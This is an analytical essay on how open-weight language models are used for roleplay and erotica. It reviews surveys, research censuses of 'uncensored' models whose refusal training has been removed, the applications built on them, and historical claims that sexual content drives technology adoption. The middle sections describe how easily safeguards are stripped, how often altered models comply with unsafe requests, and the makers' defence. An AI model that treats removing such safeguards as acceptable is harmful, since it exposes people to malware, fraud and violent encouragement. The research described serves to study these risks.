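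Stack Overflow's 2025 survey results fit the idea that cost and privacy matter to developers. About 81% of respondents were concerned about the security and privacy of their data when using AI agents, and 53% saw the cost of some agent platforms as a barrier. These answers are about agents in general, so they show a motive for choosing open models but not how many people chose them for that reason.

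None of these surveys gives a figure for roleplay, which is unsurprising given their questions. In 2025, when Stack Overflow asked what people used agents for outside particular industries, the options included language processing, connecting to other services and searching several platforms. Someone who had built an AI companion could have ticked "personalized agent creation" (18% did) or "other" (3%). In 2026, Stack Overflow narrowed the wording to tools used "in your role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*.

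In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, developers who used AI for programming mostly had it write code in areas they knew (67%) or find bugs (61%). The most popular coding agents were Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Stack Overflow's summary ranks companies and doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

### Forums and what people will admit

People who run models for fun are more likely to be on hobby forums than in these samples. The study of r/LocalLLaMA that found few comments about roleplay is the most careful work on such a forum, but it isn't a poll. Lee and colleagues selected threads with comments from 5,647 people, about 9% of the 61,408 who commented during the period, and at least half of them wrote only one comment. Choosing the most discussed threads probably also favoured subjects that people like to argue about. People who read the forum but never post are missing.

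There is even less evidence from roleplayers' own communities. Users of SillyTavern, a free program for chatting with invented characters using local or hosted models, are an obvious group to survey, but there appears to be no published poll of them with a known sample and response rate. Informal forum polls count only people who happen to see them and care enough to vote.

A good poll of SillyTavern users could show how many use open models and how much of their roleplay is sexual. Asking whether they roleplay would add little, because the program is made for it and nearly all of them would say yes. Estimating what open-model users in general do would also require knowing how large each community is. Suppose 90% of a roleplay forum with 50,000 members and 10% of a general forum with 500,000 use open models for erotica. If nobody belongs to both, that is 95,000 out of 550,000 people, or 17%,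 far below the 90% that a poll of the roleplay forum alone would find.

People may also lie on surveys. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) surveyed 180 people who had hidden their use of a chatbot. Because it selected for such people, it can't show how common hiding is, but it does show that people conceal even their use of mainstream services such as ChatGPT. Hiding something from a boss or a partner is different from lying on an anonymous form, though a developer who answers a survey at work might be cautious in both situations.

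A list experiment is a standard way to ask about embarrassing habits. Half of the respondents see four ordinary uses of a model and report only how many apply to them. The other half do the same with a list that adds erotic roleplay. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people use models for erotic roleplay, and no individual has had to admit it. With a thousand people in each half, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether a tenth of users do this or half of them do.

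## Uncensored models and the applications built on them

People who wouldn't tell a pollster what they do with a model sometimes publish the models they have altered. Anyone with modest skill and an ordinary computer can now undo an open-weight model's refusal training. Three research teams have counted the resulting uncensored models, and two of the teams also looked for applications that use these models.

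| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| How they found models | Keyword search | Keyword search, then inference from each model's ancestry | Keyword search and lists of known publishers, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Models | 8,608 | 11,598 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies |
| Applications | Not counted | 52 on the web, 229 on GitHub | 1,643 on GitHub |

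Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and model cards of language models on Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored", "unrestricted" and "roleplay". The 8,608 results came from 1,303 accounts. These figures are from the original October 2025 article. The journal added a two-page annotation in January 2026 (Sokhansanj, 2026).

Many uploaders write almost nothing about their models, so Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced where each model came from. They collected 17,104 models and mapped which ones had been fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others, and what data had been used. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as safety-trained, then trained software to infer the status of the rest from related models. The software was right about 99% of the time on the labelled models.

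The newest census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates original altered models from copies that other people compressed or repackaged. About three quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were also compressed copies, which leaves roughly 3,000 that were not. The two teams used different methods but found similar numbers of originals, with two or three copies of each.

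### What counts as uncensored

The three teams define "uncensored" differently, which greatly affects how popular such models appear. Lin and colleagues include any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. That includes base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions or refuse requests. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with almost 20 million downloads. Three others in their top ten are versions of GPT-Neo, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, before refusal training was common. Nobody had to remove safeguards from models like these, which developers download to build on or to test software.

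The models in this census had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each. Fewer than 8% had more than 10,000, so the average is not typical. The top ten account for 85 million downloads, or 47% of the total. Only one of the ten, Pygmalion-6B, with three million downloads, is known mainly for roleplay.

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The download total is a better guide to interest in altered models, but counts were missing for about a tenth of the collection. The search for "roleplay" would also have picked up fantasy models that refuse requests as often as ordinary ones.

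Both teams tested some of the models. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19%. "Unsafe" here partly means unlawful in China, since one request was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

Lin and colleagues tested 84 models that they considered uncensored on 55 harmful prompts. These models answered 69% of the prompts, compared with 23% for 22 models with safety training. The uncensored models answered 89% of the prompts about malware but only 40% of those about adult content, the lowest rate of any category. That low rate would be surprising if people altered models mainly to get erotica. However, each category had only five prompts, and the software counted any answer containing one of 227 stock phrases as a refusal, even if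 the model moralized briefly and then complied.

### More models do not always mean more demand

All three censuses found growth. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

Much of the latest growth came because uncensoring a model became easier. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025. Then somebody released a program that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. About 44% of all the originals in the census date from its last four and a half months. The program accounts for just over half of the recent output, so people using other methods probably published more than before too. The rise in uploads is not evidence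 of an equal rise in demand, which can hardly have almost quadrupled within weeks.

Repackaged copies are no better as a measure. A student in Cyprus has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds for home use, and the 364 uncensored ones show only that the student converts nearly everything. But the largest repackager takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users, so at least some of its 2,905 uncensored copies exist because somebody asked for them.

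Downloads go mostly to a few publishers. In Sokhansanj's article, the top five accounts have 60.6% of them and the top 20 have 85.8%. (The abstract mistakenly attributes the 60% to the "top 5%" of accounts, which would be 65 accounts.) People seem to return to publishers they know, and the hundreds of others attract little interest. In 10a Labs' census, 61% of those who altered models published just one.

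Sokhansanj also reports that compressed models made up 47.5% of the collection but only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that people mostly want the full-size files. This is hard to reconcile with the article's other figures. Total downloads for all GGUF models are listed as 2.76 million, but the largest account, which specialises in compressed copies, is listed with 9.2 million on its own. The 10.1% is probably too low, and home users may be a larger part of the audience than the article suggests.

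### What the makers say the models are for

Lin and colleagues sorted the uncensored models in their study by function. They reviewed the tags that uploaders used, grouped 61 of them into ten functions, and searched each model's description for those tags. A model could have several functions.

| Declared function | Models | Share of 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
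| Sexual or otherwise explicit roleplay | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Sexual or otherwise explicit stories | 2,369 | 20% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 | 2% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2% |

This is the best support so far for Goedecke's claim that people fine-tune small models mainly for erotic roleplay. Explicit roleplay is by far the most common specific purpose, and most of these models are small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection is about eight billion parameters. The three explicit categories almost certainly overlap a great deal, since a model that writes explicit stories can usually play a character too. Their combined share of the models is therefore likely to be much closer to 30%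 than to the 71% they could reach if they hardly overlapped.

Even so, the table probably exaggerates the sexual share. The search terms used to build the collection included "NSFW" (not safe for work) and "lewd", which favours sexual models. Repackagers tend to copy the original description, so one popular roleplay model with ten compressed copies would count eleven times. The explicit roleplay category also includes dark and self-harm themes that need not be sexual. The census can't settle Goedecke's claim, which was about all fine-tuning of small models, because it leaves out fine-tuned models that have nothing to do with refusals, such as those for chemistry or for translating contracts.

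### Applications on GitHub

The applications built on a model show what people did with it, which may differ from what its maker described. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for publishing code, and found 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and security tools and document processing 16% each. Sexual roleplay (76 projects) and sexual stories (16) together made up under 6%. The rest included coding tools and other specialised programs.

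Some lawyers and police officers have reason to process documents with an uncensored model, because they have to summarise violent or sexual material that an ordinary model might refuse. But many developers probably chose an uncensored model because it was easy to install. One family of uncensored models, Dolphin, is behind 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to its place in Ollama's catalogue, from which a developer can install it with a single command. That explanation is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' statement that the lack of safeguards is a deliberate design choice in these applications, because a student who types the model name given in a tutorial is hardly making a deliberate choice.

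New applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began months before the surge in altered models, so a shortage of uncensored models was evidently not holding developers back. 10a Labs attributes the increase to the growth of Ollama. Coding agents also made small programs of every kind much quicker to write in 2025. Without a count of similar applications built on ordinary models, we can't tell how much of the rise is specific to uncensored ones.

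### How many of the applications are malicious

In the 10a Labs census, a language model labelled 411 of the applications (25%) "explicitly malicious". It did this in a single pass, and nobody checked the labels against human judgement. The only other label reported was "ambiguous", which covers the remaining 1,232, so even a harmless program, such as one that summarises meeting notes, would have to fall under one of the two.

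The definition of "malicious" is also broad. It covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe an erotic chatbot or a horror game. The census lists 257 security tools, nine malware generators and 92 sexual projects. Even if the classifier labelled all 358 of these malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must be something else, perhaps general chatbots with provocative names. Some projects in the collection are malicious, including a suite of attack tools by a single developer whose most popular program had 201 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), but it is uncertain how many.

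Two security professionals from Lin and colleagues' team reviewed 1,045 GitHub projects by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They considered most of the 229 benign and 14 (6%) malicious. None of the 14 was for hacking. All were for explicit roleplay or stories, although one imitates Hitler's speeches and is not obviously sexual.

The two teams' figures for malicious applications, 25% and 6%, measure largely different things. 10a Labs' label is mostly meant for hacking and fraud, whereas Lin and colleagues count explicit roleplay between consenting adults as "cybercriminal" activity. Neither figure can serve as an estimate of the share of these applications that would help someone commit a serious crime.

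### Rare in published code, common in traffic

Lin and colleagues also looked at web applications and found a very different mix of uses. They started with 853 applications advertised as uncensored and confirmed that 52 ran on open uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered explicit roleplay.

| What the researchers counted | Share that is explicit roleplay or stories |
|---|---|
| GitHub applications (10a Labs) | Under 6% |
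| GitHub applications (Lin and colleagues) | 6% |
| Uncensored models (Lin and colleagues) | At least 30% |
| Web applications (Lin and colleagues) | At least 71% |

The web figure is high partly because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots, and they took every entry on both. They could also identify the models behind only 65 of the 188 applications that offered uncensored text, mostly by watching network traffic or reading settings pages. But the gap between 6% and 71% is too wide for the choice of directories to explain fully.

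Counts of GitHub projects can miss commercial services. A developer who writes a tool for other developers usually puts the code on GitHub, where it counts as one project even if nobody else runs it. A company that sells erotic chat has no reason to publish its code, so it isn't counted, however many customers it has. Muah.AI, an erotic roleplay site in Lin and colleagues' study, had over 14,000 active users by the count on its Discord forum and charged subscribers $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The 92 sexual projects on GitHub averaged 3.7 stars each, or about 340 in total. Stars don't measure the number of users, but one commercial site could easily have a larger audience than all 92 projects together.

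Roleplayers also need few programs, because a single chat program can serve thousands of people with thousands of characters, and the users write the characters and scenes themselves. Document processing takes more programs because each office has its own files and format. Many of the general chatbots that make up 37% of 10a Labs' list would write a sex scene if asked, but no census of code would record that use. Such a census would also miss the private servers on which UpGuard found erotic roleplay, because nobody had published anything from them.

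People who roleplay through a gateway mostly don't use models marketed as uncensored. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, at a time when roleplay made up about half of the open-model tokens there. That count probably relied on names and descriptions, and some models fine-tuned for roleplay refuse very little without calling themselves uncensored. Lin and colleagues classify MythoMax, which 18 of the 52 web applications offered, as uncensored. Still, much of the roleplay ran on ordinary DeepSeek models. It is therefore hard to estimate how many people roleplay by counting the uncensored models on Hugging Face, or to infer from the volume of roleplay how many people want refusals removed.

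There is some evidence that people will pay for models that don't refuse. About 71% of the 52 web applications charged through credits or subscriptions. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned an uncensored one from Dolphin's creator. It charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its standard uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for roleplay. But nearly three quarters of the web applications also offered closed or safety-trained models, sometimes GPT-4o, so not all of their customers came for models that don't refuse.

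### Lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse

Many lawful requests resemble harmful ones. A security tester needs working attack code to show a client that a server is vulnerable, and a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug would kill. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models intended for professional work in coding, medicine or security, and they note that questions in these fields are more likely to trigger refusals. They count these models among "malicious functionalities".

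Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, said the police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Neither man defends unrestricted models in general, which makes their comments more persuasive.

Other people object to what a particular model has been trained not to discuss. The second most liked model in Lin and colleagues' census is r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American search company Perplexity altered to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Lin and colleagues count it together with models built for hacking, though few people in the West would call Perplexity's change removing a safeguard. Sokhansanj suggests that developers could make fully uncensored models less appealing by letting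 communities or individuals adjust a model's values to their own. Someone who only wants frank answers about Taiwan, or a violent chapter in a novel, would then not need a model that also explains how to make explosives.

### The makers' defence

The developer of one widely used program for removing refusals defended it to NPR by comparing a language model to a search engine, saying that both process and retrieve information and that people can use them in many ways. He attributed criminal use to "what AI models are: namely, tools".

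The comparison with a search engine works well for facts that anyone can look up, where a refusal mostly just delays an honest user. It works less well when a model adapts information to one person's plan, finds the mistake in their code, or keeps them company while they work. Some altered models also cheerfully encouraged violent ideas, which a search engine does not do. This worried Hunter more than the information did, and he feared its effect on someone with no other social contact. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building in the United States, though nobody seems to have verified the claim.

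He also argues that letting a few companies decide what is acceptable creates a "stifling intellectual climate". If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he says, that will "lock in power structures forever". The r1-1776 case gives some support to the first claim, because a government had shaped what a widely used model would say.

The second part depends on how capable the altered models are. 10a Labs found that people most often alter models with three to eight billion parameters, which run on a laptop. Such a model can write a love scene or a phishing email, but it gives its owner very little leverage against a government or company that has unrestricted use of a far stronger one. The argument is more convincing for the largest open models, but a malicious user could also do the most harm with them.

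## Whether sexual content drives the adoption of technology

Hobbyists have altered thousands of open-weight models for explicit roleplay, and some people see this as the latest example of sex driving the adoption of a new technology. In *Pornography Drives Technology*, a law journal essay against censoring the internet, Johnson (1996) traced the pattern from movable type through photography and videotape to the early web. He wanted society to treat online pornographers as "explorers who pave the roads for civilization to follow".

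"Drives" can mean three things here. The weakest claim is that people use a new technology for sex soon after it appears. A stronger claim is that people who want sexual material pay for a technology while it is still expensive and of poor quality, and so support development that would otherwise come later or not at all. The strongest is that sexual content determines which version wins when rival versions compete.

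Dates and shares of use are enough to support the claim that sexual content was an early use of a technology. The claim that it funded the technology's development also requires evidence that the money reached the developers and that nobody else would have paid. Sexual content can have determined which of several competing technologies succeeded only if it gave one an advantage before the outcome was settled.

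### The market shares behind the videotape story

Home video is the usual example. Sony launched its Betamax recorder in 1975, and JVC launched the incompatible VHS format a year later. According to *Betamax Blockbuster* (Fox, 2017), the only recorded tapes that Betamax owners could legally buy in the first two years were pornography and films out of copyright. Mainstream films followed quickly. EBSCO's account of the early business describes a distributor, Blay, who had sold 40,000 film cassettes by March 1978 and shipped more than 200,000 others by the end of that year.

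Pornography was an early use of videotape, but it is harder to establish how large a use it was, because the most quoted figure is the worst documented.

| Pornography's share | Period | Who reports it | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of recorded tapes sold | Late 1970s | American Heritage | The historian Jonathan Coopersmith; no underlying data named |
| Under 25% of recorded tapes sold | Mid-1980s | American Heritage | The same |
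| 14% of wholesale volume | 1983 | Waterman | The trade newsletter Videoweek and the firm F. Eberstadt |
| 14% of cassette sales and 25% of rentals | 1984 | Los Angeles Times | Unnamed "industry reports" |

The first two figures come from American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* (2025), which reads as though it was written around 2000. The "more than half" figure also appears without a source in a 2014 Thrillist article, one of several that Hall criticises for repeating the legend in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars* (2026). The best documented figure is the 14% in Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*. The Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats* gives the same percentage for the following year, when it came to about $100 million.

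The "more than half" figure could still be right, because Hollywood had released little by then and a small number of keen buyers could have outspent everyone else. But it is a share of recorded tapes, and most people bought blank ones. Waterman gives the number of cassettes shipped to American dealers, so pornography's share of all tapes can be roughly calculated.

| | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
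| Blank cassettes | 10 million | 57 million |
| Recorded cassettes | 2.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Pornography's share of recorded cassettes | 50% (undocumented) | 14% |
| Pornography's share of all cassettes | About 10% | About 2% |

By these numbers, dealers received about 1.3 million pornographic tapes in both years, while shipments of other recorded tapes grew from 1.3 million to more than 8 million. The calculation assumes that shares of wholesale volume equal shares of cassettes. It also understates how much people watched recorded tapes of every kind, because by 1983 shops mostly rented them out and dozens of households could watch the same cassette.

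The number of people matters more for explaining who bought the machines. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992), the most detailed study of the contest between the formats, reports that three quarters of American owners bought no recorded tapes in the late 1970s. So at most a quarter of owners were buying pornography on tape, though a few others may have borrowed tapes or lied to the pollster. A quarter of early customers would still have been a valuable market, but most people evidently bought the machine to record television.

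### Who paid for the recorders

Patchen Barss makes a version of the funding claim in his book *The Erotic Engine*. Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* quotes his argument that less than one per cent of American households owned a video recorder in 1979, and that manufacturers and rental shops survived on pornography customers who were "willing to pay top dollar". Barss rejects the better-known story that pornography killed Betamax.

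Manufacturers depended less on American households than this implies. They made almost 1.5 million machines in the two formats in 1978 and 2.2 million in 1979, according to Cusumano and colleagues' study. Only about 40% of the 1978 machines went to the United States, and most of the rest went to Japan and Europe. The premium that people paid for pornographic tapes went to the tapes' producers and sellers. Recorders cost the same whatever their owners wanted to watch, so Sony and JVC gained from pornography only if it sold extra machines.

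Matsushita, JVC's parent company, made the largest investment. It spent at least 14 months studying how to manufacture VHS machines before formally adopting the format in January 1977, when there were hardly any recorded tapes to sell. By 1978 it could make 100,000 machines a month, more than all its Japanese rivals combined. Matsushita was counting on a mass market, and could fund the investment from its television and audio business.

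Barss's argument is more convincing for the rental shops. If a quarter of rentals were pornographic in 1984, the share in a small shop in 1979 may well have been higher, and losing that income could have closed it. Pornography may also have helped an earlier technology. According to American Heritage, a US government report on obscenity found that sex films, which camera shops quietly rented out after the Second World War, "served as a catalyst" for renting and buying projectors and cameras.

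### Why VHS beat Betamax

The adult industry put films on both VHS and Betamax, according to an industry speaker quoted in Computerwoche's *Porn industry may be decider in Blu-ray, HD DVD battle*, who also claimed that the industry had pushed the technology more than anyone else. His account conflicts with the popular story that men bought VHS because Sony banned pornography from Betamax. The Independent's *An age-old trade at the cutting edge* makes a milder claim, that pornographers "unerringly picked winning media", including VHS. Even if they did, that would not show that they helped those media win.

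Hall suspects that the story began with a misunderstanding. Sony said it would not allow adult films on its equipment, but it was probably referring to its own tape-copying service. Independent companies could copy whatever they liked onto Sony's format.

Cusumano and colleagues explain VHS's win over Betamax through recording time, alliances and manufacturing, all of which were in place before most owners cared about prerecorded tapes. The first Betamax recorded for one hour. The American company RCA had tested recorders with 200 customers and concluded that two hours was the minimum. Sony reached two hours in March 1977, only five months after JVC. But RCA then asked for a machine that "could record a football game", and Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and doubled the time to four hours within two months. Other American brands followed RCA to VHS that year. Sony did not offer more than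 four hours until 1979.

The companies also treated partners differently. Sony had started preparing to manufacture Betamax before it invited others to adopt the format, and it was reluctant to build machines for them to sell. In 1975 it refused Hitachi a licence. JVC supplied partners with finished machines and let them help develop the format. It signed up Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, followed by most of the large European brands. VHS overtook Betamax in 1978, when it made up 60% of the two formats' combined production.

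Recorded tapes became important in the 1980s. RCA had already given away two cassettes with each machine in 1978, through a deal with the film distributor Magnetic Video, which made 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. By 1980, VHS accounted for an estimated 70 to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue. Buyers then had good reason to choose a VHS recorder, and their choices led shops to stock even more VHS tapes. Cusumano and colleagues think this sped up Betamax's decline but that VHS would probably have won anyway.

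That feedback is the best remaining argument for the popular story. When each sale makes the next one more likely, a small early advantage can grow into a monopoly, so a modest number of pornography buyers might have decided which format won. But they could have done so only if VHS had clearly more pornography than Betamax in 1977 or 1978. Betamax had sold more machines until then, which gave anyone selling tapes a reason to offer both formats.

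### Minitel, telephones and the web

France's Minitel was a small terminal that connected to text services over the telephone line. American Heritage reports that between a third and a half of its early traffic was sexual, again without naming a source. Erotic chat was certainly an early and conspicuous use, but people spend far longer in a chat than looking up a telephone number. If one session in 20 is a 40-minute erotic chat and the other 19 are two-minute searches, the chat makes up 51% of the traffic measured by time. Long roleplay histories inflate token counts in a similar way.

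Sexual chat made money on Minitel because users paid by the minute through their telephone bills, and the operator shared the money with whoever ran the service. But the terminals got into people's homes because the French state had handed out millions of them free, partly to replace printed directories, and not because of sexual chat. The web later replaced Minitel even though Minitel had plenty of sexual chat.

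The telephone may be the clearest case of sexual demand paying for infrastructure. In 1996 an estimated 1.5% of all international calls were to sex lines, and many of these calls were routed through small countries that kept part of the charge. According to American Heritage, the Pacific island of Niue eventually had 10,000 phone lines, about four for each resident. These lines mostly forwarded calls to operators in places such as Toronto, so their number does not show how much the islanders' own service improved.

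Claims about the web are often based on memory. Evslin (2005), in *Pornography Drives Technology*, writes that everyone involved with internet providers knew pornography was an important reason for early demand, but he gives no figures. Digital Trends says that pornography sites adopted safer card payments years before Amazon or eBay existed. That cannot be right, because both companies opened in 1995, when the commercial web was only a year or two old. Netscape, which made a web browser, developed the encryption that came to protect card numbers.

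American Heritage gives more specific examples. Pornography companies were behind some systems for verifying online payments, and Playboy invested in hidden marks to identify copied images. A company called Virtual Dreams put half of its $700,000 monthly profit, or about $4.2 million a year, into interactive video. This is the kind of evidence that would support the funding claim, but it is unclear how much of that work anyone outside the business used. Pornographers also offered video over fast connections around 2000, while Hollywood held back for fear of piracy.

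Since videotape, sexual content has been a poor predictor of which technologies succeed. According to Digital Trends, pornography producers preferred HD DVD, which lost to Blu-ray, and pornography did not prevent 3D television from failing. Digital Trends also argues that pornography held back video on demand, because cable companies' pay-per-view services became so closely associated with it that the big studios stayed away. Netflix and iTunes later succeeded without offering pornography.

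Coopersmith (2000), in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, makes a more limited claim than Johnson. He argues that pornography stimulated interest in new media when they were expensive, partly because these media offered privacy and easier access. American Heritage adds that pornography became less important as more of the public began using them. This pattern fits videotape reasonably well, even if pornography didn't determine which format won or fund the factories.

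### Roleplayers and the first open models

The Internet History Podcast says that pornography played "basically no role" in the development of computing, partly because early computers could handle only text. Erotica needs only text, though, and hobbyists started using language models to write it early on.

In 2021 volunteers built KoboldAI, a program for writing stories and text adventures with open models such as EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J. People around the project fine-tuned models for different kinds of fiction, including Erebus, trained in 2022 on six collections of adult writing. Another group released Pygmalion-6B, a version of GPT-J trained to play characters in conversation, in January 2023. Meta's first Llama model appeared a month later. In March llama.cpp made it possible to run Llama on an ordinary computer, and KoboldCpp, a version of llama.cpp for storytelling, followed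 within weeks. SillyTavern, a chat program for roleplayers, appeared in the same few months.

Roleplayers were among the first people to run open models at home, and some of them wanted sexual content from the start, though many also wrote ordinary adventures. Researchers were using open models before them, having worked with GPT-2 since 2019. For home use, the claim that people seeking sexual content were among the early users is as well supported as it is for videotape.

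Roleplay may have come first partly because a weak model's mistakes matter less in it. In early 2023, a model with six billion parameters could play out a flirtation or a sword fight for a few exchanges but could seldom write a working program.

### SuperHOT and longer memory

The best example of a technical contribution from sexual roleplay is SuperHOT, a small set of add-on weights for Llama. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev trained it for explicit roleplay in 2023. It became known for lengthening the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

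Llama's context window was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. If a character's description takes 600 tokens and each exchange takes 300, fewer than five exchanges fit before the program has to start dropping the oldest. This makes the model worse at roleplay, because it loses the beginning of the scene. With a window of 8,192 tokens, about 25 exchanges fit.

Simply giving Llama more text didn't work, because of how it keeps track of word order. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and it marks the token's position by rotating pairs of those numbers. Each pair turns at its own fixed speed:

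angle = position × speed

When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles depends on how far apart they are. Llama had been trained on distances of up to 2,048 tokens. Longer distances produced combinations of angles that were absent from its training, and its output became incoherent.

Kaiokendev's solution was to squeeze the longer text into the familiar range by multiplying every position by a quarter:

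new position = position × 2,048 ÷ 8,192 = position ÷ 4

The token at position 8,000 now gets the angles for position 2,000, and the one at 7,000 gets those for 1,750. Two tokens 1,000 apart therefore look 250 apart, a distance well covered in the model's training. The drawback is that neighbouring tokens are only a quarter of a step apart, which was not in its training either. The model adjusts to this much more easily than to unfamiliar long distances, and kaiokendev's fine-tuning used only about 1,200 examples. The code change took a couple of lines.

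SuperHOT was made for sexual roleplay, but it solved a problem that general chatbots also had. Other hobbyists soon merged it into chatbots such as Vicuna, so people with no interest in erotica benefited as well.

People also had other reasons to want longer context windows. Within days of kaiokendev's post, four researchers at Meta published a paper on the same method, which they called position interpolation. They extended Llama models to 32,768 tokens with about 1,000 steps of further training. They explained the method's stability by showing mathematically that the largest possible error in the model's comparisons was about 600 times smaller than when positions ran past the trained range. They acknowledged the hobbyist's work as concurrent. Open models would have had longer windows perhaps a week later if nobody had wanted erotic roleplay.

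The hobby's later influence is harder to isolate. A member of r/LocalLLaMA soon improved the method by squeezing the slow-turning pairs and leaving the fast ones almost unchanged, which keeps neighbouring words distinct. This grew into a technique called YaRN, which both DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use. So gpt-oss, which Goedecke thought OpenAI had purged of erotica, relies on a method that derives partly from work on an erotic chatbot. But the forum had many interests besides roleplay, and programmers needed long context windows at least as much as roleplayers did.

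Much of the other technology hobbyists depend on came from people with no evident interest in roleplay. Microsoft researchers developed the method behind small add-ons like SuperHOT, the developer who wrote llama.cpp had previously written a speech recognition program, and Meta paid for Llama itself.

### What roleplayers pay

One person volunteered the time to make SuperHOT. Roleplayers may also have contributed money, and OpenRouter's data allows a rough estimate. The ten leading open model families there processed 33.8 trillion tokens in the thirteen months that Aubakirova and colleagues counted. If 52% of those were roleplay, that is about 17.6 trillion tokens. Customers paid $0.39 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3, and the median for all uses was $0.73. At those prices, roleplayers would have spent roughly $7 million to $13 million. If between 15% and 27% of roleplay was sexual, that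 part would have come to about $1 million to $3.5 million.

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. One year's spending on roleplay through the largest gateway could therefore have paid for one or two such runs if the money had reached a developer, but most of it went to the companies that host the models. DeepSeek and Meta earn nothing when a roleplayer uses their published weights on somebody else's server.

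The estimate leaves out subscriptions to companion sites, which could easily be worth more. Muah.AI alone would take in about $3.4 million a year if all 14,000 active users that Lin and colleagues counted paid its lowest price of $19.99 a month, though many probably paid nothing. Such income can keep hosts and small fine-tuning projects going, much as pornography may have kept video shops open. But the companies that train the large models get their money from advertising, online shopping, cloud services and investors. The evidence is far too weak to show that any of them released a model because of erotic roleplay.

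### Which models win

DeepSeek is the best candidate for a model family that roleplay made successful. It led open-model traffic on OpenRouter in 2025, when roleplay and casual chat made up most of its use there. But it was also cheap and good at reasoning, and its traffic kept growing in 2026 as agents and business applications came to account for much of the demand.

Other successful models, such as Qwen and gpt-oss, don't fit the claim that sexual content drives adoption well, since roleplay doesn't obviously explain their downloads. Qwen also overtook Llama, even though the popular roleplay model MythoMax was built on Llama 2.

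The timing also doesn't fit the claim. Roleplay was most prominent among home users in 2023 and on OpenRouter in 2025, and no model family gained a lasting lead from it in either period. Coding use grew quickly during 2025, and coding customers pay far more for a model that does the job well. Most of that money still goes to closed models, judging by spending on Vercel's gateway.

Language models also lack most of the feedback that drove Betamax out of the market. A household that switched from Betamax to VHS had to buy a new recorder, which could not play its old tapes. Someone who roleplays through a gateway can switch models by choosing another name from a menu, and can keep the same characters because these are mostly plain text. An early lead among roleplayers therefore gives a developer little protection from competitors. Add-ons such as SuperHOT tie people to one base model, but few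 users of hosted models need them.

### Image generators

Add-ons matter much more for image generators, so sexual demand had a better chance of influencing which models people adopted. Most add-ons that hobbyists made for Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, worked only with the version they were trained for. Civitai, a site that opened that autumn, became the main place to share them.

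Stability AI unintentionally tested this demand in November 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering sexual images out of the training data much more strictly than before. Users complained loudly, and many stayed with version 1.5, which had a growing number of add-ons. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter, but many hobbyists still preferred version 1.5 for a long time.

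This looks more like a case of sexual content determining which technology succeeded than anything in the history of videotape. But version 2.0 also used a different component to interpret prompts, which made it worse at imitating named artists and celebrities and gave people who didn't want nudes a reason to be annoyed. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. Sexual demand was probably part of the reason version 2.0 failed, but nobody has measured how large a part.

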